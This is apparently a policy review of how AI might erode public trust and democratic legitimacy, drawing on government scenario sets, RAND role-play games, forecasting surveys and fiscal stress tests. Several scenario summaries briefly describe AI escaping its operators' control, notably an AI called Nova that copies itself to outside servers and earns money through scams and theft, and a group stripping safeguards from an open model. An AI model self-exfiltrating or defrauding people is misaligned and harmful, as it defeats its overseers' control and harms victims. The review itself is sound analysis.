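Better public services don't prevent this. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and the office uses the same sentence in both to describe what citizens gain, including better healthcare. Yet people in Augmented Growth largely trust AI, while many in Transformation Economy march against it. The office evidently doubts that good services make up for lost work. If they don't, there is a limit to how much output legitimacy a government could gain from AI. But Transformation Economy also differs in that two American companies dominate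 the market and most of the profits go abroad, so resentment of foreign companies could explain some of the anger.

Slow Burn doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the fewest job losses yet considerable opposition to AI. In Open Frontier, firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, and AI systems that escape their operators' control cause outages, but opinion is only mixed. Slow Burn probably includes this opposition because its writers needed reasons for AI use to stay low. Public resistance is one, along with unreliable systems and legal liability. In that case, distrust is partly a cause of the Slow Burn future but a result of the one in Transformation Economy. Strong opposition without mass job losses is plausible, since much of the real opposition to AI so far has been to data centres.

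The office acknowledges that its six uncertainties do not explicitly focus on AI's effects on society. It also thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, particularly if it led the government to intervene. But the scenarios exclude new policy by the British government, so they don't show how it might respond to public anger, even in the two where populist parties campaign against AI.

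These stories are also mostly about trust in AI, which is different from trust in government. Someone who distrusts AI may still rely on parliament to regulate it, and marching or voting for a populist party is a normal use of democratic rights. The office mentions a loss of trust in democratic processes only in Slow Burn, after hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online. Its outlook for the 2030s comes closer to the question of legitimacy. It suggests that if AI keeps replacing workers, people may no longer be able to earn a living from their labour, and society could need a new social contract.

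In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, who controls AI seems to matter at least as much as how many jobs it takes. One scenario, "Big AI", has two endings, and many office workers struggle in both. In the first, dissatisfied users can switch from American AI to a European company's models or to community-built ones. A few governments try out job guarantees. Some people are gloomy and others euphoric, but the story includes no protests. In the second, five American companies seem to have divided the world market among themselves, and those still operating in Europe hint that they will leave if it doesn't relax its rules. Unemployment rises only slightly, yet protests break out. This fits Baccini and colleagues' argument that an economic shock is more divisive when voters can identify a group of outsiders who gain from it.

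Job losses don't lead to protest in every set of scenarios. *Foresight on AI*, by the Canadian government's foresight team, Policy Horizons Canada, includes a future in which AI undercuts wages, makes jobs harder to find and leaves many workers correcting its mistakes. The team lists implications for employment, business and productivity, but none for trust or cohesion. In one comic strip, a company that replaced its staff with a faulty AI system asks a former employee to come back. She declines because AI now lets her run her own business.

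### Companions and people who refuse AI

AI companions weaken human ties in both the least and the most disruptive of the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI for friendship, therapy and romance, and are less motivated to form human relationships. In Take-Off, many people prefer AI to human friends, which damages social trust. The office therefore treats this harm as possible without mass unemployment or superhuman AI. Similarly, in the Centre for Future Generations' scenario Big AI, companies sell video calls with flattering digital humans, and psychologists report social withdrawal and family tension.

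Policy Horizons Canada is less pessimistic about AI companions. In its scenario "Wired for connection", AI could help people who face language barriers or find social situations difficult, and could warn users about abusive partners. Some people prefer AI relationships and lose contact with their local community, but they aren't necessarily lonely. A survey that measured only loneliness would therefore miss the loss of ties between neighbours.

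AI may also separate people who use it from people who don't. In one Canadian story, a woman introduces herself to a man in a pub at a time when people expect their AI agents to make introductions. He leaves the table, and his agent sends her a rejection that criticises her for not using one. A drawing of a railway station in 2035 is more ambiguous. The departures board is out of service, and a sign directs passengers to ask their AI assistant or a robot. A man without smart glasses looks lost, and a passer-by's glasses suggest offering him help. The AI encourages a small kindness, but the man might not have needed help if the station had kept its board working.

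In the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario, millions of people choose to avoid AI. They are reacting to an AI system called Nova, which copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from scams and theft, before its developer shuts the copies down. The sum is small, but people wonder what the next generation of AI might attempt. "AI-refusers" hold technology-free gatherings and support businesses that promise human service. The gatherings could strengthen ties among those who attend, but refusers and AI users might meet less often, which would weaken ties between the two groups.

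### Decisions without appeal and information without trust

In another Canadian future, "Algorithms in the shadows", organisations rush to adopt unreliable AI, and it is almost impossible to know who is responsible for a decision. A woman with good credit and a good job applies for 22 homes and gets an instant rejection each time. Her landlord's AI system has recorded her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights, as an unknown man, and has treated toys on the patio as a sign of an unauthorised occupant. It shares these conclusions with other landlords. Those landlords could override the rejections, but she can't correct the mistake because she doesn't know why she was rejected.

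Redress is possible in this future, but slow. In an invented letter, an insurance company repays a customer $8,634.74 in 2035, after a class action. Its discriminatory AI had inflated some customers' premiums during a period that began ten years earlier.

Policy Horizons Canada warns that bad experiences like these could reduce trust in both AI and the institutions that use it. It also expects that challenges to AI decisions could create bottlenecks and tie up the courts. A right to appeal would therefore do little for throughput legitimacy unless the government also paid for enough people to hear the appeals.

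Public anger can also reach companies that did nothing wrong. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the scenario endings by the Centre for Future Generations, a company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, and a research group finds a way to remove its safeguards. Ransomware attacks then overwhelm retailers and local governments, while disinformation spreads on social media. Trust in digital news falls, and older people feel increasingly alienated as younger ones adapt. Few people distinguish between companies that release their models and companies that keep them private, so the outrage falls on the whole industry. Governments eventually improve their defences, but people still rely more on vigilance than on trust.

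### Four European futures about legitimacy

Dujardin and colleagues describe four versions of the European Union in 2050. In one, citizens make most decisions directly with the help of AI. In another, experts in government take control. In a third, technology companies do, and in the fourth, citizens withdraw from a system they no longer trust. The researchers call these futures extremes and do not consider them probable.

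In "AI-facilitated direct democracy", wearable devices send people daily requests to vote. People can vote themselves, automate their votes on some issues or delegate them to other citizens. AI explains the options and combines the results, and people also meet in person for discussion. Citizens trust the publicly owned AI partly because they helped develop it.

This system should have very high input legitimacy, but the number of votes exhausts many people. They vote without thinking or stop paying attention, and a vocal minority gains influence. Elected politicians mainly moderate debates, so it is less clear whom to blame for a bad decision, and politicians may be tempted to shift responsibility to citizens or experts. In a story set in a Czech city, a woman who voted against building insect factories the day before asks the deputy mayor when she will see the decision.

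In "Technocratic governance overreach", politicians who struggle to form coalitions appoint unelected experts, who use data and AI to improve services. Voters are satisfied and pay less attention to how the government reaches its decisions. Like-minded experts then fill the courts, parliament loses influence, and elections matter less. The government also overlooks marginalised groups whose needs are poorly represented in its data.

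Maria Lopez, a former union organiser with arthritis, campaigns against this government although she depends on its healthcare and housing. She suspects she may be living better than she would under a democratic government. Dujardin and colleagues conclude that a government with excellent services can still be "democratically poor", because people also need the power to question and change the system. De Jongh and Theuns similarly argue that good performance makes a government more desirable but not more democratic.

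Dujardin and colleagues also warn that if people accept a government mainly for its results, an external shock it can't control may quickly cause a political crisis. They expect a government whose legitimacy rests more on how it makes decisions to be less vulnerable. This is plausible, but it assumes that people are more patient with failure when they have had a say. Menzner and Schweizer's German panel gives some reason for doubt, since past satisfaction with the government did little to protect trust in parliament, although satisfaction is different from having a say.

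In "Big Tech power grab", governments in financial trouble come to depend on technology companies for digital services and loans, and the companies eventually take over much of the state. Citizens receive tokens for goods, services and votes, and people with higher social scores get more. The scores depend partly on obedience and consumption. The companies hold public consultations but choose the possible answers beforehand. People who report a problem may receive "Justice Coupons", and the companies use their complaints to collect more data.

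An opinion poll in this scenario might show widespread satisfaction, but it would be hard to interpret, like the approval ratings in Rwanda, because the companies shape the news, reward compliance and can hide dissent. Even sincere approval wouldn't establish that the companies had a right to rule. The scenario as a whole is far-fetched, but a consultation with a predetermined result is plausible.

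"Citizen pushback" also starts with powerful technology companies and opaque AI. Governments ignore protests and protect the companies, so some people leave to form off-grid communities. Like the AI-refusers, they may grow closer to the people around them but lose contact with everyone else. In the story of Zee, a 17-year-old in rural Germany, some residents oppose letting new members join. The community has no university, and Zee doesn't know how to pay to attend one elsewhere.

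When people leave a government they distrust, the new communities they form aren't automatically more legitimate. Many don't meet democratic standards in how they make decisions. Because the communities reject the state's police, radical groups have an opportunity to organise armed forces of their own. People who rely on public healthcare may be worse off if their community cuts itself off from the wider system. National governments later try to win citizens back through dialogue, with some success among the young, but the EU remains fragmented.

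Jobs lost to AI play almost no part in any of these four futures. People lose faith mainly because they can't influence or understand decisions, or because someone else profits from controlling them. In Transformation Economy, by contrast, politics is mainly about lost work and unequal gains.

### What could restore trust

The Centre for Future Generations gives the most detailed account of a recovery. In the "Licensed utopia" ending of Diplomacy, dozens of countries sign a treaty that requires developers of advanced AI to get licences and accept inspections. The companies also pay a 25% AI tax, which the treaty countries share. Public feeling about AI had turned sharply negative after Nova's escape, but it starts to improve, partly because of this cooperation.

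Researchers in this story have also found a reliable way to detect AI deception, so the public may be reassured by the treaty, by safer AI or by both. The cause matters because a government could sign a treaty but couldn't count on a scientific breakthrough. Trust needs less repair in the Centre's "A bright winter", where progress slows and most people have time to adapt and increasingly regard AI as an ordinary tool.

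In the European set, trust depends more on whether citizens can see what their participation achieved. EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026), a summary of the project, recommends setting clear standards for genuine participation and giving citizens feedback that shows the effects of their contributions. For the woman in the Czech city, this could mean a prompt explanation of how many people voted, what the authorities decided and why. This remedy costs much less than a global treaty, and researchers could test it now.

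The table compares the four sets.

| Set | Role of trust | Main causes of distrust or weaker ties | What might restore trust | Society described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Mostly an outcome, but an input in Slow Burn | Job losses, AI companions, fake media | Better public services, if most people keep their jobs | United Kingdom, 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations | An outcome, and in Diplomacy also a reason for governments to act | Job losses, the power of a few companies, cyberattacks, AI that escapes control | Slower change, or a treaty with inspections | Mainly the United States and Europe |
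| Policy Horizons Canada | Mostly background, discussed as a possible implication | Unexplained decisions, personalised media, reliance on AI agents | Audits and compensation | Canada, around 2035 |
| Dujardin and colleagues | The main subject | Rule by experts or companies, and participation that changes nothing | Visible results from participation, face-to-face discussion, independent checks on power | European Union, 2050 |

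### Shared evidence and shared assumptions

Agreement among several sets of scenarios is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Policy Horizons Canada's claim that unfair automated decisions can turn people against institutions has some support from Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though the size of the effect on trust is unknown.

All four sets of scenarios also include a decline in the quality of information. The persuasion experiments support part of this, but in the scenarios people also stop trusting the news and elections. That loss of trust is mostly an assumption, because nobody has measured how years of conversations with persuasive AI would affect trust in elections.

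The link between job losses and political anger has better evidence, from studies of robots in western Europe and Chinese imports in the United States. It is less clear that people would direct this anger at AI, as they do in the British protests. Displaced workers could instead blame immigrants, their employer or the government, and automation has so far been less contentious than offshoring. The British report's evidence on public sentiment doesn't settle this, because it comes from a few sources on the attitudes of British people who mostly still have work. Those sources found hopes that AI would improve healthcare, worries about jobs and strong support for regulation.

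The claim that AI companions will weaken human relationships rests more on assumption. The Government Office for Science argues that long reliance on AI designed to please its users may reduce people's tolerance, empathy and ability to resolve conflicts. The concern is reasonable, but the trials so far lasted only weeks and did not measure trust in strangers. Most American adults in Rainie and Anderson's poll shared the concern, but this adds little support because they and the scenario writers may have read the same worrying stories about chatbots.

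Some of the agreement may also come from writers reading one another's work. In the Centre for Future Generations' 2025 scenarios, professionals manage teams of AI instead of doing "content-level work" themselves, and governments struggle with how to "enforce these techniques globally" once researchers have made AI safer. Both phrases reappear in similar passages of the 2026 British set, which probably drew on the earlier scenarios or on a source common to both. Agreement between the two sets therefore shouldn't count as two independent judgements.

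All four sets of scenarios come from rich democracies. Except in the Big Tech future, the writers generally assume that unhappy people can protest, vote for another party or openly refuse to use AI. In a country such as Rwanda, where people can't safely do these things, the same unhappiness might go unnoticed until it was severe.

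## What role-play exercises found about unrest and public trust

Unlike written scenarios, role-play exercises let players decide how their characters behave. But exercises on advanced AI usually cast players as officials, executives or policy advisers, so the results are better evidence of how people in charge might handle unrest than of whether it would occur.

### Hostile messages and existing distrust

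RAND has used its two-hour "Day After" format to study how a foreign power could exploit unrest over AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their worries about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

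The players concluded that the hostile messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But nobody in the games played that audience, so this explanation, which informed people found plausible, still needs testing on a real one.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues partly support the explanation based on existing distrust, since AI increased signatures mainly among people who already agreed with the cause. A campaign to bring people onto the streets may likewise work best on those who are already angry, though rioting is a much bigger step than signing a petition. But AI also changed the opinions of people who had not agreed, so existing distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

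If the players are right, correcting individual falsehoods would achieve little, because the distrust would remain. Arnold and colleagues recommend treating public trust as a national security priority. They propose supporting retraining, helping communities become more resilient, teaching people about AI and seeking credible safety commitments from AI companies. These are reasonable ways to earn trust, provided the companies keep their commitments.

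Calling trust a security matter might also lead a government to dismiss genuine complaints about lost jobs as foreign propaganda, which would give people another reason to distrust it. In the scenario, the grievances are Americans' own, and China only exploits them. The players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack apart, and working out who was responsible in time to respond.

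They also found gaps in the government's plans. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough knowledge of the AI systems involved. The United States and its allies lacked a good way to identify the culprit together. These findings deserve more weight than the one about public opinion, because players found the gaps while trying to carry out a task, and anyone can check afterwards whether a plan or legal power exists.

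### Job losses and actions agreed in advance

RAND also ran 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026 on two scenarios about economic disruption, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In the second, players acted as leaders of companies and civil society groups, according to a summary of RAND's *Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*. Most games had 10 to 16 players, who included former officials, business and civil society leaders, and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

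*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of the role-play games, which it presents as preparation for a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs much faster than retraining schemes and unemployment benefits could respond. Players also repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight, capture the political process and concentrate wealth enough to destabilise democracy.

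This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of games. The scenarios were about economic disruption, so players had good reason to discuss it, and many of them probably knew the same arguments about AI and power. RAND also used an internal AI tool to compile the findings from the notes, and staff then reviewed the findings. The tool could have merged remarks that players meant differently or left out a view that only one player held.

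Players did not agree on a solution, which may be the more useful finding. They thought that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could make the country fall behind economically and geopolitically. A government that chose speed would be asking displaced workers to make sacrifices for a national goal they might not share, which is a problem of legitimacy as well as economics.

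Shenk and colleagues recommend settling several matters before a crisis makes deliberation impossible. Governments could authorise emergency spending that starts when job losses cross a set threshold, and plan how to deal with dominant AI companies through measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. They could also test new ways for people to earn a living and contribute to society, including a shorter working week and national service.

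The timing of such measures affects their legitimacy. A parliament that debates them in a calm year can hear from unions, companies and the towns most at risk, whereas a cabinet in an emergency will hear mainly from its own advisers. But a law passed in advance can give a later government powers that voters have forgotten they approved.

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises to ask what other organisations could do alongside governments. They suggest that employers, unions, charities, professional bodies and community groups plan for changes in work, pay for retraining, strengthen local resilience and give people credible information about AI's risks and benefits. Even a small firm that uses AI could put a named executive in charge of it and let staff override the system when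 a decision has serious consequences.

In research on earlier job losses, Brand and Burgard found that people who had been laid off took less part in community organisations, so those organisations might lose members when a town needed them most. If people already distrust AI companies, as players of the Societal Warfare game believed, reassurance from those companies will do little to persuade them. They might trust a union more, especially if it were also willing to pass on bad news.

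### A boom with too little work

In mid-2026 the Windfall Trust, a group that works on the economics of AI, brought more than 40 specialists in economics, technology and public policy to the Peterson Institute in Washington. The Trust's *Brief #13* describes the scenario they discussed, which is set in 2030. Economic growth has nearly doubled, but underemployment (usually meaning less work than one wants) has risen from 8% to 14%, and graduates are among those affected.

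Those figures were assumptions. The participants predicted what would follow: more unrest, fewer births, and retraining that wasn't enough. The exercise is evidence that a group of specialists expected trouble if AI raised underemployment to 14%, even in a fast-growing economy, but not that AI will raise it that far.

The period from early 2009 to mid-2013 is a rough historical check on the prediction. The broad American measure often called underemployment counts the unemployed, people who want a job but have stopped looking, and part-timers who want full-time work. If the scenario used that measure, the country has already had a rate that high, because it was around 14% or higher throughout those years. Two large protest movements, the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, emerged during that time, but there was no general breakdown of order.

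That comparison may be too comforting, since the economy was weak at the time and nearly everyone could see it. Andy Hall of Stanford, in an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), argues that a boom would change the politics because voters would be furious about being shut out of it and might even prevent it.

Hall examined polls and historical parallels and found anxiety about AI among American voters, but no populist backlash. He expects a backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame. Hall calls the threshold a hypothesis, but it is useful because later events could prove it wrong. A prediction that unrest will rise is much harder to test unless it specifies how much and by when.

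### AI companies and unions in one room

The exercises so far involved few worker representatives. On 29 and 30 July 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with other groups, held a workshop in Washington with the Windfall Trust. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that about a third of the 46 participants came from industry, including leading AI companies, and that most of the others came from unions and civil society groups.

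Participants worked with two versions of 2030 that Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* had already set out. In "Slow", AI improves more and more slowly and mostly affects office work. More people have too few hours or unstable incomes, but the official unemployment rate doesn't rise enough to make governments respond. In "Fast", AI and robotics advance quickly, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to people who own assets. They then worked backwards to what governments and others should start doing in 2026 in either case.

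Participants worked in small groups to revise a starter list of proposals, add their own and vote on the most promising. In the discussions about the United States, proposals with more support included wider collective bargaining, more training and taxes on wealth from AI. Participants in the global discussions favoured giving workers a voice in how companies develop and use AI, and requiring impact assessments when governments buy it. Both of these proposals would give people more say in decisions that affect them, so they have more to do with input and throughput legitimacy than with better results.

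The workshop's rules prevented anyone from attributing views to individuals, and about two-thirds of participants came from outside industry, so a proposal could have done well in the vote without support from any AI company. The result therefore doesn't show a deal between unions and AI companies. The starter list must also have influenced which ideas participants considered, although they could add to it.

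Some groups wanted trigger points that would automatically expand unemployment insurance or other help, much as Shenk and colleagues recommend. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. In the "Slow" scenario, a trigger based on the unemployment rate might also never go off, even while millions of people struggled to find enough work.

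Participants also disagreed about training. Those discussing the United States generally prioritized it in both futures, while those in the global discussions saw it as most relevant to "Slow" and preferred public investment and social protection in "Fast". The Windfall Trust's earlier group had predicted that retraining would not be enough, which is compatible with thinking it worthwhile. Many participants felt uneasy that their solutions might not match the disruption in "Fast".

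In the global discussions, the strongest resistance was to pausing AI agents already in use to review their effects. Opponents thought it made more sense to deal with risks before deployment. They have a fair point about prevention, but some harms become clear only once a system is in use, and people who suffer them may care a great deal about whether anyone can stop it. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept issuing debts for almost three years after it had attracted heavy criticism.

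### Rehearsing a public revolt

AI companies run private exercises too. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are working through what would happen if a catastrophe involving AI, most likely a large cyberattack, led to a public and political revolt, according to *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan. OpenAI said that it uses a range of scenarios to prepare and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

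The planning reportedly focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. That might produce better-informed laws, but it is different from preparing to regain the public's trust. In his article, Hall makes a related objection to the companies' proposals for sharing the gains from AI. He argues that people affected by a change usually have to extract a new social contract from the powerful, and that the powerful can't hand one down before the public has decided what it wants.

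Many industry insiders also told Axios that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months. Unlike most results of these exercises, this forecast has a deadline. It should be possible to judge by October 2027 whether they were right, although people could disagree about what counts as "major".

### What players' behaviour can show

Girven, who helps run RAND's games, says they are meant for preparedness, not prediction, and counts players' moments of hesitation as data. These moments can reveal what decision-makers lack. In a scenario called "Two Moonshots", China announces a $200 billion effort to build advanced AI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for help. The need for a credible way to verify such technical claims came up repeatedly over six games. Officials can learn from this that the government needs its own experts,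 even if nothing like the scenario ever happens.

Quick agreement in a role-play exercise is hard to interpret. The Conversation's *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (2025) describes a RAND Europe game in which players acted as policymakers and chose between strict, moderate and minimal regulation of AI in health care. They typically agreed within minutes, despite the complexity of the subject. The choice may have been easier than it looked, but nobody's job or treatment depended on the outcome. Real regulation takes longer partly because people who expect to lose by it object.

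The public is missing even from exercises where its behaviour matters a great deal. The Insider's *МВФ провел симуляцию «ИИ-апокалипсиса»*, a Russian-language report based on a Bloomberg story, describes a two-day simulation the International Monetary Fund held in December 2025 with 50 experts in finance and technology. In one of its two scenarios, public resistance and regulation slow the spread of AI. The organisers built this resistance into the scenario, so the experts could work out its economic consequences but not whether it would occur.

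Union officials and charity leaders know useful things about the people they represent, but they are not a representative sample of them. The UK's Government Office for Science partly addressed this by commissioning research, included in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, on how members of the public saw its 2023 scenarios. Even so, people who read about mass unemployment and say they would march might stay at home, just as most people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition never did.

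Better design could make the games more informative. The Conversation's article reports that researchers want more work on how to run them as experiments. For example, RAND could randomly assign groups to two versions of a script that differ only in whether most citizens trust or distrust the government. If players facing a distrustful public turned to the police sooner, that would be evidence that distrust changes how officials behave. Research on real protests would still be needed to learn how citizens would respond to the police.

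## Economic resilience in forecasts, public finances and income support

Suppose two towns each lose a thousand office jobs to AI, one over ten years, mostly as older staff retire, and the other in a single spring, when an employer dismisses everyone at once. People in the first town may hardly notice. In the second, hundreds of people are looking for similar work at the same time, and some will never earn as much again. Economic resilience, the ability of households, firms and public finances to absorb a shock like this and recover from it, largely determines whether job losses reduce trust.

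Income can stay low for a long time after a job loss. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research in which people who lost a job to technological change had larger long-term earnings losses than people who lost one for other reasons. A decade after mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. A town's employment rate can also recover even if the workers who lost their jobs don't. The towns most exposed to Chinese imports generally regained their employment, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labour market.

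It also matters who loses work, because a clerk with rent to pay can't wait a year for the right job as a lawyer with savings can. Dynan and colleagues report an estimate that workers exposed to AI are generally better placed than others to change occupation, but that millions of them, many in clerical and administrative jobs, would struggle to do so.

It also matters what help people get and whether it seems fair. After the Lindø shipyard closed, people judged the Danish government and the European Union by what each had done to help.

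### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports the most detailed survey so far of what AI might do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to answer the questions.

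Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability, which is close to the definition of "advanced AI" in this report. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% probability, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

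In the overall forecasts, the median in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030, and economists expected unemployment of 5% in both 2030 and 2050. The forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress differed more from current conditions, as the table shows. The table combines the two groups of AI specialists, as Karger and colleagues did in most of their analysis.

| Group | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, overall forecast | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Yearly growth in 2045–49, if rapid | Wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050, if rapid |
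|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% | 80% |
| AI specialists | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% | 75% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% | 80% |

In February 2026, 62% of Americans aged 16 and over were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. Ageing explains some of the decline that the economists expect. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 under slow AI progress (59.2%) and rapid AI progress (55.0%). In a population of about 270 million, the gap of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs.

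The economists' median forecast has labor force participation falling from 62% to 55% over 24 years, or about 0.3 points a year. In the pandemic, it fell by more than three points in two months, though most of that loss was temporary and the forecast decline would not be. Much of such a gradual decline could happen through early retirement and young people never starting work, unlike the sudden mass layoffs in some of the role-play exercises.

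But the economists were much less certain than the median suggests. Karger and colleagues also asked them for high and low estimates and pooled the answers. Assuming rapid progress, the pooled answers imply about a one-in-seven chance that less than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, which would be an unprecedented change in how people in a rich country live. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives roughly a 2% chance of both.

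The 14% is easy to misquote because it is the probability of a certain level of AI, not of a given number of lost jobs. Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether it would arrive. Better tests of AI's abilities won't settle the disagreement about economic effects. Two economists can agree that AI will outperform most workers by 2030 and still expect very different job markets, because one of them thinks firms will take decades to adopt it, as they did with electricity.

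Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the final sample included just two of the famous economists they had hoped for. The survey also closed before most of the advances of 2026, so the same people might now consider rapid progress more likely. It included no forecasts of trust, protest or legitimacy. The closest measure was life satisfaction, which economists expected to fall only from 6.7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale by 2050 under rapid progress. Some of them did mention that social unrest could slow growth.

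A similar contrast appeared earlier, at the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston in October 2024. Thirty economists, policy experts and forecasters imagined unemployment as high as 40% when they wrote about the most extreme of three AI scenarios, but their own numerical forecasts for 2030 stayed close to conventional ones.

### How a growing economy can bring in less tax

Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. If AI moves income from workers to owners, tax revenue can fall even as the economy grows. In a hypothetical economy, the government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. If AI raises output by 10% but cuts the labour share from 60% to 45%, tax revenue falls slightly, from 24% to about 23.9% of the original output.

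| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Labour income | 60 | 49.5 |
| Capital income | 40 | 60.5 |
| Tax on labour income | 18 | 14.9 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 9.1 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 23.9 |

Revenue per 100 of output falls from 24 to 21.75, so output has to grow by about 10.3% to keep total revenue the same. When the economy is 10% larger, workers as a group earn 17.5% less than before. Specialists at the Windfall Trust's exercise in Washington were worried about this kind of boom.

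Displaced workers also need support. Suppose the government initially spent all of the 24 it collected, including 8 on benefits, and benefit spending then rises by a quarter, to 10. Total spending is now 26 and revenue is about 23.9, leaving a deficit of about 2.1. Closing it through growth alone would require output to be almost 20% higher than at the start.

A modest increase in the tax rate on capital income, from 15% to 18.4%, would also close the gap, allowing the government to collect the full 26. The political obstacles are more worrying than the size of the increase, because owners of capital can lobby against it, move profits abroad or invest elsewhere.

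The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-technology think tank in Washington, argues that fears for the tax base are exaggerated. In its model (ITIF, 2026), growth alone brings American tax revenue back above its starting level by the second year. Revenue would stay below that level only if the labour share fell to about 47% in the second year and about 21% by the tenth, which ITIF considers close to implausible. The result is similar in the made-up budget, where a labour share of 21% would require output to be 32% higher for revenue to hold, and growth of 2.8% a year achieves that in a decade.

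The forecasts support ITIF on this point. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast a labour share of 45% in 2050, and the AI specialists forecast 40%. But ITIF's test is lenient. A government whose revenue takes several years to return to its old level will still be in trouble, because pensions, health care and teachers' pay will cost more by then.

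### Stress tests of public finances

*Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026), by Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), includes a stress test of how a falling wage share would affect the public finances. In this scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76, a drop near the upper end of what economists have modelled. GDP is the same as in the OBR's main projection, but tax revenue falls from about 38% of GDP to under 35%.

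The calculation works like the one for the made-up budget, but without the growth. The OBR estimates that tax takes 46% of wages and 27% of profits, a gap of 19 percentage points. Moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits would therefore reduce tax revenue by 20 × 0.19, or 3.8% of GDP. AI on this scale would add considerably to a problem Britain already has. Even without such a shock, the OBR expects public spending to rise by about 9% of GDP over the same period, largely because of ageing and health costs.

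The true loss could be bigger, because the OBR assumes that existing taxes would capture the extra profits, although some might end up abroad, and it leaves out the cost of supporting people without work. The Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* includes both lost tax and support. Its simulations of ten-year revenue for an average rich country, under six sets of assumptions, range from roughly no change to a fall of 15%. Once support for displaced workers is added, the worst result is a fall of 28%, which suggests that supporting these workers may cost a government nearly as much as the tax they no longer pay.

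*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND report by Price and Suresh (2026), simulates the effect on the United States if AI displaces 10% of workers or all of them. It notes that 84% of federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. The report treats all of this as tax on labour, which overstates the danger somewhat, because Americans also pay individual income tax on dividends and capital gains. But it usefully distinguishes between expensive and cheap AI. If a few companies can charge a lot for AI, most of the lost wages become profit, and the government could recover the revenue by roughly doubling corporate tax rates. If competition makes AI very cheap, there may be little profit to tax. Consumers would benefit from lower prices, but the government would have less money for people who had lost their jobs.

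Dynan and colleagues are much more optimistic about the American budget. They start from an official projection in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later, then add four scenarios for AI's effects. Debt ends up lower than projected in all four, by 39% of GDP in the mildest and 49% in the harshest. In the harshest scenario, unemployment is 2 percentage points higher, labor force participation is 4 points lower, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

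This doesn't contradict the OBR, because Dynan and colleagues assume AI makes the economy grow faster, while the OBR held output fixed. In their harshest case, GDP is 35% higher after thirty years. The tax mix still matters a great deal. If workers in the richest fifth shared in the same gains, debt would fall by 94% of GDP instead of 49%. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, likewise finds that growth has by far the largest effect on projected deficits, and lists income support and lower-taxed capital income among the forces that could offset this effect.

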